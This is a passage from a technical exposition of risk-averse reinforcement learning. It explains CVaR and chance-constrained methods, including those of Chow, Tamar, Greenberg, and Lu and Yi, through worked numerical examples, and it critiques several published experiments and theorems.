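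Hau and colleagues name several later algorithms with the same error. Stanko and Macek (2019) published a faster version of the 2015 method. Chapman and colleagues (2019) used it to analyse whether a system stays in a safe region, although they hinted at the problem, and Jin and colleagues (2019) used it to plan the motion of automated vehicles. Ding and Feinberg (2022 and 2023) relied on the same exchange without stating it. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) extended the method to agents that are unsure of the model. Rigter and colleagues' remedy for needless caution starts from the same 2015 equality, so it does not guarantee the lowest CVaR either. Their observation that several policies can share the lowest CVaR is still correct, as the first coin example shows.

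For minimizing static CVaR, the older method of tracking the cost so far is the sound choice. Hau and colleagues confirm that their result does not affect this method. Godbout and Durand advise training a policy for one target risk level, as methods of this type do, and describe such methods as limited to a single α. That limit applies to a policy trained for one value of w, but a complete table of remaining allowances works for every α, because α affects only the final choice of w.

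The objection about size is weaker when costs come in regular steps. On the obstacle map every move costs 1, so the number of moves so far determines the cost so far. For each w, a plan of up to 200 moves needs about 666,000 combinations of state and cost, compared with about 70,000 combinations of state and risk level, but each update is an average instead of a linear program. If the costs are energy readings with many decimal places, the planner has to round them, and the table can become impractical.

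The planner can also avoid needless caution in this table by breaking ties in favour of the lower mean. In the first coin example at w = 10, both actions after a coin cost of 0 have an expected excess of 0, so the agent can gamble. The planner should first compare all the values of w that give the best CVaR, because w = 5 also gives a CVaR of 12 but requires the agent to pay.

The 2015 method is still useful as a check. The best achievable CVaR is at least the value the method reports and at most the true CVaR of any policy. A planner can run the method, fix the policy it produces and estimate that policy's CVaR by simulation. In the heads-or-tails example, the reported value is 96 and the policy's CVaR is either 100 or 114, depending on how the policy breaks the tie. If the two figures are close, the policy is close to the best possible. If they are far apart, the planner cannot tell from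 these figures alone whether the policy is poor or the reported value is too optimistic.

Nested CVaR avoids this difficulty because it is consistent over time, but it is a different objective from static CVaR. In the first coin example at α = 0.5, the nested planner pays 3 in both cases, like the agent that recalculated at every step. The nested planner therefore has a higher mean and a higher static CVaR than the agent that committed to gambling.

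## Learning a policy under a limit on tail cost

The planners in the previous section minimise the tail average and require the transition probabilities. A company may instead want to minimise its average cost while keeping its worst outcomes within a fixed limit, and it may have only a simulator to learn from. Chow and colleagues address this problem in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*.

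Each run has two totals. The agent tries to keep G low on average, and the limit applies to J. The two can be the same cost, or G might be travel time and J damage to the vehicle. The agent minimises E[G] subject to one of two constraints:

CVaR(J) ≤ d  or  P(J ≥ d) ≤ α

As before, the chance constraint, on the right, suits yes-or-no failures, and the CVaR constraint suits losses that vary in size. Chow and colleagues discount costs under the CVaR constraint. They don't discount them under the chance constraint, because in many engineering applications a future threat matters as much as a present one. With a discount factor of 0.95, a crash 50 steps ahead would count 8% as much as a crash now. Their analysis allows costs to be discounted or not under either constraint.

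### Turning the limit into a price

In the machine example, plan A pays 8 for a service, while plan B skips it and pays 50 with probability 0.1. Suppose the limit on CVaR at α = 0.15 is 20. Plan A meets the limit, but plan B has a CVaR of 33.3 and breaks it. The policies in this method choose actions at random, so the owner can also skip the service with some probability p. The mean cost is then 8 − 3p. For p up to about 0.94, the worst 15% of outcomes consists of breakdowns and paid services, and the CVaR is 8 + 28p. The best policy within the limit skips the service 43% of the time, with a mean of 6.71 and a CVaR of 20.

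An agent without a model can look for such a policy in three steps.

1. It replaces CVaR with the earlier formula that takes a minimum over w, known as the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. (Chow and colleagues write ν for w.) Every w gives a value at or above the CVaR, so a policy meets the limit exactly when some w gives a value of d or less. The agent can therefore treat w as one more number to adjust.
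2. It puts a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of violation. The result is the Lagrangian, L = E[G] + λ(w + (1/α) E[max(J − w, 0)] − d). The agent lowers L by changing w and the policy, and raises it by changing λ.
3. It estimates the slopes of L from sampled runs. The probability of a run is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities, and only the latter depend on the policy's parameters θ. The slope of the run's log-probability is therefore a sum over the actions taken, written S below, which the agent can calculate without knowing the transitions.

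After each batch of runs, the agent makes three updates, where the averages and shares are taken over the batch:

w ← w − a₁ × λ × (1 − (share of runs with J ≥ w)/α)

θ ← θ − a₂ × average of S × (G + (λ/α) max(J − w, 0))

λ ← λ + a₃ × (w + (1/α) × average of max(J − w, 0) − d)

The first update moves w towards the value-at-risk, raising w when more than a fraction α of runs have costs of at least w. The second makes high-cost runs less likely, with an added penalty of λ/α for each unit of cost above w. The third raises λ while the estimated CVaR exceeds the limit. The algorithm keeps each updated quantity within fixed bounds.

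The step sizes a₁, a₂ and a₃ shrink over time at different rates, so that w moves fastest and λ slowest. The policy then adapts to a nearly settled w, and λ adapts to a nearly settled policy. For a chance constraint, the agent doesn't need w. It adds a flat penalty of λ to every run with J ≥ d, and raises λ when the share of such runs exceeds α.

### One update by hand

Suppose the owner sets p through a parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and starts at θ = 0, where p = 0.5. S is then 0.5 for a run that skips the service and −0.5 for one that buys it. In 20 runs, the owner buys the service ten times for 8 each and skips it ten times. Nine of the runs without service cost 0 and one costs 50. G and J are the same cost here. Let w = 10 and λ = 0.2, with step sizes of 1 for w, 0.1 for θ and 0.01 for λ.

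- **w:** One run in 20 costs at least 10, so the slope is 0.2 × (1 − 0.05/0.15) = 0.133, and w falls to 9.87. With more updates it would approach 8, the value-at-risk for this p.
- **θ:** The breakdown has a weight of 50 + (0.2/0.15) × 40 = 103.3. Each service has a weight of 8, and the free runs have a weight of 0. The average is (10 × (−0.5) × 8 + 0.5 × 103.3)/20 = 0.583, so θ falls to −0.058 and p to 0.485. Without the extra charge the average would be −0.75, and p would rise.
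- **λ:** The estimated CVaR is 10 + (0.05 × 40)/0.15 = 23.3, which exceeds the limit by 3.3, so λ rises to 0.233.

A single breakdown supplied almost everything the agent learned about the tail, a weakness that the next section takes up.

*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a rule similar to the one for w to track the value-at-risk of single-step costs, although it minimises CVaR instead of limiting it. For a tail fraction of 0.05, the estimate rises by 0.95 times the step size after a cost above it and falls by 0.05 times the step size after any other cost.

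### Learning before the run is over

The three updates require complete runs, and their estimates vary widely when runs are long. Chow and colleagues therefore also give actor-critic versions, in which the critic estimates the expected remaining cost. After each step, the algorithm compares the critic's previous estimate with the cost just observed plus the critic's new estimate. It uses the difference to correct both the critic and the policy (the actor).

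Because the penalty (λ/α) max(J − w, 0) depends on the total J, the critic's input must include the cost so far. Chow and colleagues add a remaining allowance s to the state, much as Bäuerle and Ott did for planning. The allowance starts at w, and a step with second cost D changes it from s to (s − D)/γ. At the end of the run, the agent receives a penalty of (λ/α) max(−s, 0).

Dividing by γ keeps the allowance in the units of the current step. Suppose w = 3, γ = 0.9 and the second cost is 2 in each of two steps. The allowance goes from 3 to 1.11 and then to −0.99. Discounting this shortfall of 0.99 over two steps gives 0.8, the amount by which the discounted total of 3.8 exceeds 3. With s in the state, the Lagrangian for fixed w and λ is an ordinary sum of costs, apart from a constant, so standard methods apply.

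One version updates w only at the end of a run, because whether the run's cost exceeded w isn't known until then. The other updates w at every step, using the critic to estimate how the expected cost would change if the initial allowance were slightly higher or lower. The method that learns from complete runs uses policies based only on the original state, so it can miss the best policy unless the designer adds s to that state too.

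A larger state need not require more data. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) minimises CVaR with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from samples, and tracks a running budget like s, rounded to a grid. A known formula gives the next budget, so the algorithm can use each observed step to update its values for every budget on the grid.

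### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Chow and colleagues prove that the run-based method converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy, meaning that no small change in θ lowers the average cost without exceeding the limit. They assume that every run ends within a fixed number of steps, that action probabilities change smoothly with θ, that some policy keeps the tail cost strictly below the limit, and that the step sizes shrink at suitable rates.

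The actor-critic theorem also requires the critic's error to vanish, and it assumes that the agent samples states in proportion to their discounted frequency rather than in the ordinary way, by following the policy. Chow and colleagues leave a proof for ordinary sampling to future work.

Neither theorem limits the cost of runs during training. The multiplier λ changes slowest and can start too low, so the agent may break the limit many times before λ has much effect. This does no harm in a simulator, but on a real machine each of those runs could be an accident.

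Even the final policy may break the limit. The proof shows that the policy meets the limit only if λ settles below its upper bound. If λ reaches the bound, the algorithm doubles the bound, but this may never help. Suppose the machine's owner starts at p = 0.97. Every run that costs anything is then among the worst 15%, so the CVaR is the mean divided by 0.15. Skipping the service more often lowers both the mean and the CVaR, so the algorithm moves p towards 1, where the CVaR is 33.3. This is above the limit of 20, so λ keeps rising, but a larger λ only strengthens the push towards p = 1. A designer should therefore start from a cautious policy and test the final one on fresh runs.

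The method avoids the fault in the 2015 planner described in the previous section, because it has no adversary and only minimises, over both w and the policy. Hau and colleagues list it among the methods their counterexample does not affect. Apart from sampling error, it can only overestimate CVaR, which is the safe direction. In the hand calculation, the estimate was 23.3 because w had not settled, while the true CVaR at p = 0.5 is 22.

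### Buying before the price rises

In Chow and colleagues' first experiment, a buyer must acquire a good within 20 steps. The price starts at 1, and at each step it doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. Waiting costs 0.1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.95. The buyer minimises the expected total cost under one of two limits: the CVaR of the total cost at α = 0.05 must be at most 3, or the probability that the total cost reaches 3 must be at most 0.05. Chow and colleagues trained with 500,000 sampled runs and tested each final policy on 10,000. The baselines were the same algorithms without a limit.

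| Method | Limit | Mean cost | Standard deviation | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete runs | None | 1.177 | 1.065 | 4.464 |
| Complete runs | CVaR | 1.997 | 0.060 | 2.000 |
| Complete runs | Chance | 1.994 | 0.121 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic | None | 1.113 | 0.607 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, w updated every step | CVaR | 1.326 | 0.322 | 2.145 |
| Actor-critic, w updated after each run | CVaR | 1.343 | 0.346 | 2.208 |
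| Actor-critic | Chance | 1.817 | 0.753 | 4.006 |

All three policies trained under a CVaR limit meet it easily. The actor-critic method that updates w at every step cuts the CVaR by 36% compared with its baseline and raises the mean cost by 19%. The method that uses complete runs produces a policy whose mean cost is about 50% higher than that of the actor-critic policy.

Chow and colleagues attribute the gap between the cautious policy's CVaR and the limit to the policy being only locally optimal. They suggest combining it with the risk-neutral policy until the CVaR reaches the limit, and they justify this by the convexity of CVaR. But convexity applies to sums of costs, not to a random choice between policies. For example, an even mix of plans A and B has a CVaR of 22, above the 20.7 average of their separate CVaRs. The suggestion still works if the agent picks one of the two policies at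 random before each run, because the CVaR changes continuously with the probability of picking each one.

A policy can meet a chance constraint and still have a high average cost in its worst runs. The policy in the last row has a value-at-risk of 2.3, which is within its limit of 3, but its worst 5% of runs have an average cost of 4.006. That average is 3.331 for the actor-critic baseline, which has no limit.

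The experiment shows that a limit can shrink the tail, but not that the algorithms find good policies. The published formula sets the purchase price at the larger of 5 and the current price, but then no run could cost less than about 3.1, which contradicts the table. The paper describes 5 as a maximum, which suggests that the price is instead capped at 5. In that case, a buyer who accepts the opening price pays exactly 1 with no risk, which beats all seven policies on both mean and CVaR unless another parameter is misprinted.

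It also does not test whether the agent needs to know the cost so far. Until the purchase, that cost depends only on how long the buyer has waited, and the original state already includes the time.

### Showing advertisements

The second experiment uses an Adobe simulator fitted to data from a Fortune 50 company's website. At each of 15 steps, the agent sees 31 numbers describing a user and picks one of four classes of advertisement. It maximises the expected number of clicks per user, discounted by a factor of 0.98 per step. The stated limit requires the worst 5% of users to produce at least 0.12 clicks on average. Training used a million runs.

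| Method | CVaR limit | Mean clicks | Standard deviation | Reported tail average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete runs | No | 0.396 | 1.898 | 0.037 |
| Complete runs | Yes | 0.287 | 0.914 | 0.126 |
| Actor-critic | No | 0.581 | 2.778 | 0 |
| Actor-critic | Yes | 0.253 | 0.634 | 0.137 |

The limit reduces mean clicks by 28% for the first method and by 56% for the second. Chow and colleagues conclude that their algorithms keep worst-case revenue above the company's target.

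But the reported tail averages cannot describe the worst 5% of users. One click is worth at least 0.98¹⁴, about 0.75. If the worst 5% had a positive average, fewer than 5% of users would never click, and the overall mean would be above 0.7. The figures fit an average over the lowest 95% of users, which would be the confusion about α described at the start. On that reading, the actor-critic baseline got no clicks from 95% of users, and the other 5% clicked on almost everything. The limit would then have led to policies that got clicks from more users but fewer clicks overall. A company might want that, but it doesn't protect against the worst 5% of outcomes.

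### When no single price is right

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, object that Chow and colleagues show no meaningful relation between the original problem and the version that replaces the limit on tail cost with a penalty. This objection is somewhat harsh, since the convergence proof links the two problems locally, but their optimal values can differ.

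The machine example with a limit of 20 shows the gap. The best policy within the limit has a mean cost of 6.71. If the owner minimises L over p and w for each multiplier, the largest minimum is 6.58, which no policy within the limit can achieve. A multiplier of 0.107 makes L flat near p = 0.43, but always skipping the service gives a lower L, even though it breaks the limit.

Holding w fixed removes the gap. At w = 8, the mean and the charge both change in proportion to p, and the best Lagrange multiplier gives exactly 6.71. Lee and colleagues apply this idea to a different measure of risk, where fixing the auxiliary variables leaves an ordinary constrained MDP. They prove that using a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint is then exact if some policy stays strictly within the limit. They search over the auxiliary variables separately. For the result to cover the whole problem, this condition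 must hold throughout a region around the best values of these variables. A neural network that cannot represent every policy adds an error, which is small if the network is flexible enough.

Their algorithm can use a standard reinforcement learning method for the policy updates, and they report fewer violations of risk constraints on standard benchmarks. However, they measure CVaR over the costs of single steps, pooled across all runs and times, instead of over the total cost of a run, which can hide harm that accumulates. Suppose each run has ten steps and costs are not discounted. Under one policy, every run has a cost of 1 at a single step. Under another, one run in ten has a cost of 1 at every step, and the rest cost nothing. A tenth of all steps cost 1 in both cases, so the per-step CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1 for both. The CVaR of total cost is 1 under the first policy and 10 under the second.

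### Certifying a chance constraint

One way to enforce a chance constraint is to limit the expected cost instead. If J is never negative and its mean is at most αd, then by Markov's inequality J reaches d with probability at most α. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an expected-cost limit can imply a probabilistic one without being equivalent to it. Plan B, for example, costs 20 or more with probability 0.1, so it meets a chance constraint with d = 20 and α = 0.15. But its mean cost of 5 is above 0.15 × 20 = 3, so it violates the expected-cost limit.

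Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, directly limit the probability that a policy will exceed its cost budget. They build a table of this probability for each state, time and remaining budget. At the final time, each entry is 1 if the budget is exhausted and 0 otherwise. Each earlier entry is an average of the entries that can follow it, as in ordinary dynamic programming.

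The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it draws the same number of samples for every state and action. It then fills in the table using the most dangerous transition probabilities consistent with those samples. The algorithm also rounds budgets down and costs up, so these approximations can only overstate the danger. The same samples are used for every policy, so the agent doesn't need to test each one separately.

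With S states and A actions, the number of samples that suffices is, up to logarithmic factors,

SA × (1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²))

With high probability, the algorithm then returns a policy that meets the chance constraint. Apart from any error in the planning step, the policy's return is within ε of that of the best policy that stays at least ρ below the permitted probability. Lu and Yi prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The first term is the same as for risk-neutral learning, so they conclude that a chance constraint can make computation hard without necessarily requiring much more data for learning.

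That conclusion is less encouraging for very rare events. The margin ρ cannot exceed the permitted probability α, so 1/ρ² is at least 44 for α = 0.15 and at least a million for α = 0.001. The theorem also covers only deterministic policies and requires a known bound on how many states can follow each action. It assumes a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation problem, but does not guarantee that a fast one exists.

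Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated 14-bus power network, a standard test case, with a battery that can charge, discharge or stay idle. The constraint allowed accumulated line overload to exceed a threshold with probability at most 0.15. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the method selected the best policy in the candidate set in all 60 trials. An expected-cost limit based on Markov's inequality produced no policy with up to 10,000 samples. Even with perfect knowledge of the network, its return was lower, but only by 0.2%, so the direct method's main advantage in this test was that it needed less data.

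They also give a policy gradient method that learns from sampled runs without estimating transition probabilities. Like the method of Chow and colleagues, it isn't guaranteed to find the global optimum. It adds a final test on fresh runs, and accepts the policy only if the observed share of violations is at least ρ/2 below the permitted probability α. Otherwise it returns "unresolved" instead of a policy. With one constraint, α = 0.15, ρ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the test takes about 3,000 runs and accepts the policy if the share of violations is at most 0.125. In the example of the machine owner who drifted to p = 1 under a CVaR limit, the test would reject that policy if the owner had instead set a chance constraint that plan B breaks, such as a probability of at most 0.05 of paying 50.

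## Learning from rare bad outcomes

When the machine owner in the previous section learned from a batch of 20 runs, almost all the information about the tail came from a single breakdown. Any agent that estimates CVaR from experience has this problem, with or without a Lagrangian constraint, because only a fraction α of its runs fall in the tail. Concentrating on those runs makes learning slow and can also stop the agent from learning a good strategy it has already tried.

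### The slope of a tail average

An ordinary policy gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters θ in the direction that lowers the average cost. In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) showed how to do the same for CVaR. They work with rewards, but the derivation is the same for a total cost Z with density f(z) and value-at-risk v.

1. The CVaR is (1/α) ∫ z f(z) dz, where the integral runs over costs from v upwards.
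2. A change in θ alters the density and also moves v. If f′ and v′ are their slopes with respect to θ, the slope of the CVaR is (1/α) (∫ z f′(z) dz − v f(v) v′).
3. The slope v′ is unknown, but the tail always has probability α. The integral of f over the tail therefore never changes, which means that ∫ f′(z) dz = f(v) v′.
4. Substituting this into the second step removes v′ and leaves (1/α) ∫ (z − v) f′(z) dz.

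Since f′ equals f times the slope of log f, the last integral is an average over the tail, which an agent can estimate from samples. As before, let S be the sum, over the actions in a run, of the slopes of their log-probabilities. From N runs, the estimate is

slope of CVaR ≈ (1/(αN)) × sum of S × (Z − v) over the runs with Z ≥ v

where v is the cost of the αN-th worst run. This is the tail term of the previous section's update for θ, except that the agent finds v by sorting each batch instead of adjusting w gradually.

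In the owner's batch of 20 runs, with α = 0.15, the tail contains the breakdown at 50 and two services at 8, so v = 8. The services have zero weight, and the breakdown contributes 0.5 × 42 = 21. Dividing by 0.15 × 20 gives a slope of 7, which is exactly right because the batch happened to contain the expected number of breakdowns. With two breakdowns the estimate would have been 14, and with none, as in more than a third of such batches, it would have been 0.

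Subtracting v is essential. In an ordinary policy gradient, the agent may subtract any constant from the cost because the effect averages out over all runs, but it does not average out over the tail alone. Tamar and colleagues give the example of a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, at α = 0.5. Raising θ by 1 raises the CVaR by 1, so the true slope is always 1. Without the subtraction, the formula gives 1 + 0.80θ, which is 9.0 at θ = 10 and has the wrong sign at θ = −2, where it is −0.6.

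The estimate is slightly biased because the agent must also estimate v, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues prove that the method converges to a local optimum if, among other conditions, the batches grow over time. One schedule that qualifies has about 450 runs at the hundredth update and 2,300 at the thousandth. The proof also assumes that total cost varies continuously, so that no single value has positive probability. This assumption excludes the situation in which the method fails worst.

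### Tetris and the fifty worst games

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, with the usual 10 × 20 board and seven shapes. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, and each game stopped after at most 1,000 steps. A player can clear single lines for a small but steady score, or wait for a chance to clear four together. Waiting earns up to four times as much per line but lets the pile grow.

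The CVaR method and an ordinary, risk-neutral policy gradient method started from the same partly trained policy. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, the CVaR method used only the 50 worst games. Over 10,000 test games, its final policy had fewer very low scores and a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy, but a lower average score. The two policies differed most in how they treated wells, which are deep gaps between filled columns. Filling a well can earn a high score, but creating one raises the pile, and the CVaR policy discouraged creating wells more strongly.

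This is good evidence that the method changes behaviour in a sensible direction, but the only comparison was with a risk-neutral method, so it shows little about how close the policy is to the best one. The policy also chose moves from the board alone, and the best policy for CVaR may need the score so far as well.

The shortage of data gets worse as α falls. In a second experiment, Tamar and colleagues used α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, which left two games in the tail. The better game set v and so had zero weight, which meant that each update depended only on the worse one.

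Importance sampling can help an agent learn from rare bad outcomes. The agent trains on a simulator that makes bad events more common, then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose a simulator raises the chance of a breakdown under plan B from 0.1 to 0.5. Each breakdown gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each run without one gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average cost is still 5, but the batch contains about five times as many breakdowns. In Tetris, importance sampling made learning more than twice as fast.

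In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) calculate how much an agent could gain in this way. If it could draw every run from the tail, the variance of the estimated slope would fall to at most α times its usual value. At α = 0.05, 1,000 such runs would give an estimate at least as precise as 20,000 ordinary ones. The actual gain is smaller, because sampling the tail exactly requires already knowing what causes the worst runs.

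### When the good strategy is outside the tail

Greenberg and colleagues also identify a second fault, which more data does not fix. Suppose the machine owner sets α = 0.05 and currently skips the service with probability 0.8. Eight per cent of runs end in a breakdown, so the worst 5% all cost 50. If the owner skips slightly less often, the worst 5% are still all breakdowns and the CVaR is still 50, so the slope is zero and the policy stops changing.

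Always buying the service would cut the CVaR to 8. The owner already buys it in a fifth of all runs, but those runs are outside the tail, so they don't affect the update. The CVaR starts to fall only once the owner buys the service more than half the time.

Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". It can occur whenever more than a fraction α of runs share the same worst result. The slope of zero is correct here, because no small change in the policy affects the CVaR. Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a tiny amount of noise to discrete scores so that their theorem applies. The noise would separate the tied runs, but the owner still would not learn from it that the service is worth buying.

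An unusual batch can break the deadlock by chance. In a batch of 400 runs, the tail holds the worst 20, and the owner expects 32 breakdowns. Fewer than 1% of such batches have under 20 breakdowns, which would leave room in the tail for other outcomes. With batches of 40 runs, about 12% give a nonzero slope, so larger batches are less likely to break the deadlock at any given update.

Greenberg and colleagues prove a general version. If a share b of runs, larger than α, is tied at the worst result, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

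n × exp(−2N(b − α)²)

With α = 0.05, b = 0.25 and 400 runs per batch, the chance of escaping in a million updates is below one in ten million.

The test problem is a maze in which reaching the target earns 16 points and each step subtracts 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of runs. The guard deducts a random amount that averages 32 points, so the average deduction over all crossings is 6.4, and the short path has the better average score. But in the worst 5% of crossings the deduction averages about 76 points, so the longer, unguarded path is better for CVaR at α = 0.05.

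In some batches, the ordinary CVaR method took the long path in up to half of the runs, but none of those runs was among the worst 5%. In most updates, every run in the worst 5% had reached neither the guard nor the target and had scored exactly −32. The agent never learned to prefer the long path. Starting from a risk-neutral policy did not help, because that policy favours the short path.

### Relaxing α and sampling harder conditions

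The remedy of Greenberg and colleagues, an algorithm named CeSoR, changes both the runs that count and the conditions in which they take place.

It first replaces α with a larger fraction that falls linearly from 1 to α over the first 80% of training. With α = 0.05, the agent learns from the worst 41% of runs halfway through training. Good strategies can therefore influence the policy early on.

The algorithm also oversamples difficult conditions. The designer chooses some features of the environment that the training system can control, such as the probability of a guard and the average charge. After each batch, the algorithm makes conditions similar to those in the worst runs more likely in the next batch, and corrects for this with importance weights. A fifth of every batch still comes from the original conditions, in case the agent's weaknesses change as it learns.

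In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when both changes were combined. With only the relaxed α, it learned the short path, and with only the harder conditions, it was as blind to success as before.

The machine example shows why relaxing α can fail. At first the owner learns to skip the service, because skipping it is cheaper on average. By the time the fraction has fallen to 0.3, few runs include a service. Those runs are among the costliest 30%, so the update makes them even rarer.

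It is less clear why harder conditions should correct this. Greenberg and colleagues say that the sampler keeps the agent averse to risk while the fraction is high, but exact importance weights would cancel the oversampling on average. Their implementation limits each weight to between 1/5 and 5, which they say is for numerical stability, but the limits may also be part of why the method works. If the sampler makes nine in ten machines defective, exact weights of 0.11 and 9 would restore the average cost of 5 for skipping the service. With the limits, the weights are 0.2 and 5, and skipping appears to cost 13.2 on average, more than the price of the service.

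In a second test, a car had to follow an erratic driver for 30 seconds without colliding. The lead driver chose a new action 20 times per run and braked hard with probability 0.002 each time, so only about 4% of runs included an emergency stop. At α = 0.01, the ordinary CVaR method had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral method. CeSoR improved CVaR by 28% over the other methods. Its car kept a longer distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that the risk-neutral car had.

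The third test was to allocate servers to handle user requests, which occasionally surge. The ordinary CVaR method kept eight servers running at all times, while the risk-neutral method normally kept four and responded slowly during surges. CeSoR normally used five and added more when a surge came. It achieved a better CVaR than the ordinary CVaR method, with a smaller drop in average performance.

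All three tests used simulators, where a designer can create as many emergency stops as needed. On a real road, oversampling hard conditions means seeking out dangerous situations, although Greenberg and colleagues point out that a company could collect more driving data at risky hours. The designer must also know which conditions to vary, because the sampler cannot make the cause of the worst runs more common if it is not among those conditions.

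### Learning the whole distribution

A policy gradient method that keeps only the worst runs discards most of its data. Distributional reinforcement learning uses every run to estimate the whole distribution of the remaining return for each state and action, not just its mean. The designer can then calculate CVaR, or any other risk measure, from that distribution.

An agent can represent the distribution by its quantiles. The total cost is at or below the quantile at level u with probability u. To learn this quantile, the agent raises its estimate by u times the step size after a sample above the estimate, and lowers it by (1 − u) times the step size after a sample below. These changes balance when a fraction u of samples fall below the estimate, so the estimate settles at the quantile.

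The earlier gamble costs 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. If an agent learns its quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the estimates converge to 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. Their average is 2, the correct mean, and the average of the worst two is 5, the correct CVaR at α = 0.4.

The agent can learn after each step, without waiting for the end of a run. It adds the cost just observed to each quantile it has learned for the next state, and treats the results as samples. If a step costs 10 and leads to this gamble, the samples are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20. If the agent's current estimate of the 0.9 quantile is 12, one sample in five is above it, so the estimate moves up by an average of 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1 times the step size. It keeps rising until it reaches 20.

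Dabney and colleagues developed this quantile method in 2018. In a second paper that year, *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a neural network to estimate the quantile at any level u given as input. For risk-averse behaviour, the agent draws levels only from the worst α share of the distribution, averages the corresponding quantiles for each action, and chooses the action with the best average. That average estimates CVaR, and the agent recalculates it at every step.

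This is convenient, but Lim and Malik object in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022) that the resulting policy may optimise neither static nor nested CVaR. The earlier examples show how the rule can fail to optimise each of them.

In the coin example at α = 0.5, the rule applies the original α again after the toss, so the agent pays 3 whichever way the coin falls. It behaves like the agent that recalculated its plan halfway through, and its static CVaR is higher than that of an agent that commits to gambling.

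In the warning-light example at α = 0.15, suppose the owner can pay 40 to avoid the risk of a breakdown. The learned distribution for running the machine has a CVaR of 33.3, so an owner following the rule runs the machine. The nested CVaR is 50, so a nested planner would pay. The rule measures the risk of the whole remaining distribution, as a static criterion does, but chooses again at every state, as a nested criterion does.

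To optimise static CVaR, Lim and Malik replace the rule with one that tracks a threshold, as Bäuerle and Ott's planning method does. Unlike that method, the new rule uses the learned distributions to find the action with the lowest expected excess over the threshold. In the coin example, the agent then gambles after a coin cost of 10, as the best static plan requires.

Learning the whole distribution does not make rare events occur more often. The agent's estimate of the gamble's top quantile can rise only after it has seen a cost of 10. Greenberg and colleagues also report that the limitations they found in CVaR policy gradients affect distributional methods for CVaR.

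### How many samples are enough

At best, these methods are guaranteed to converge, but the guarantees don't bound how much data an agent needs. The clearest recent results are for nested risk and cover a family of measures that includes CVaR.

The optimized certainty equivalent of an uncertain reward X is

max over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] }

where u is a utility function that never decreases, has diminishing returns, and satisfies u(0) = 0 with a slope of 1 there. One interpretation is that a person who expects to receive X takes a fixed amount η in advance and values the remainder, which may be negative, with u. If u(t) is t/α for losses and 0 for gains, the result is CVaR on the reward scale. For plan B at α = 0.15, the best η is 0 and the value is −(0.1 × 50)/0.15 = −33.3. An exponential utility gives entropic risk instead, whose sample requirements grow exponentially with the horizon.

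Mortensen and Talebi's paper on these measures uses the same kind of simulator and method of estimating transition probabilities as their work on entropic risk. The table shows how many samples suffice to find a policy within ε of the best for S states and A actions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The CVaR entry is an earlier bound that they cite, which is tighter because it scales with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ) rather than the sixth power that their general method gives.

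| Measure applied at every step | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|
| Mean | SA / (ε² (1 − γ)³) |
| CVaR | SA / (ε² (1 − γ)⁴ α²) |
| Mean–variance | SA / (ε² (1 − γ)⁸) |
| Worst case | No finite number |

For CVaR, there are also two lower bounds on the number of samples any algorithm needs in the worst case. The older one is (1 − γα) SA / (ε² (1 − γ)⁴ α), and Mortensen and Talebi prove a new one of SA / (ε² (1 − γ)² α²) for small enough ε. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, ignoring constants, the upper bound is 40,000 times the risk-neutral number, and the older lower bound, which is the larger of the two here, is 1,900 times that number. Even the best possible algorithm would therefore need far more samples on the hardest problems than risk-neutral learning does.

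Mortensen and Talebi conclude that the necessary data scales as 1/α², where α is the tail fraction. Their result establishes this for very small α, but their lower bound exceeds the older one only when α is below about 0.0001 at γ = 0.99, or about 0.01 at γ = 0.9. For a more usual α of 0.05, the bounds do not show whether halving α doubles or quadruples the necessary data.

The last row of the table is an impossibility result. Suppose one machine always works and another fails once in a million uses. Their worst cases are completely different, but an agent needs millions of samples to tell them apart reliably. If the second machine fails once in a billion uses, the agent needs billions. No fixed number of samples is enough for every such pair. Mortensen and Talebi prove that the same problem arises for any optimized certainty equivalent whose utility is minus infinity for some losses, unless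 the measure is the mean. The result also holds for static risk. CVaR avoids the problem because at α = 0.05 an event with a probability of one in a million can make up only one part in 50,000 of the tail.

### Learning without access to every state

A simulator that can start from any state is a strong assumption, and large problems have too many states to list. In *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025) study an agent that starts each run at a given state and learns from the states it reaches. A Markov risk measure is a nested measure in which the risk of the future depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there.

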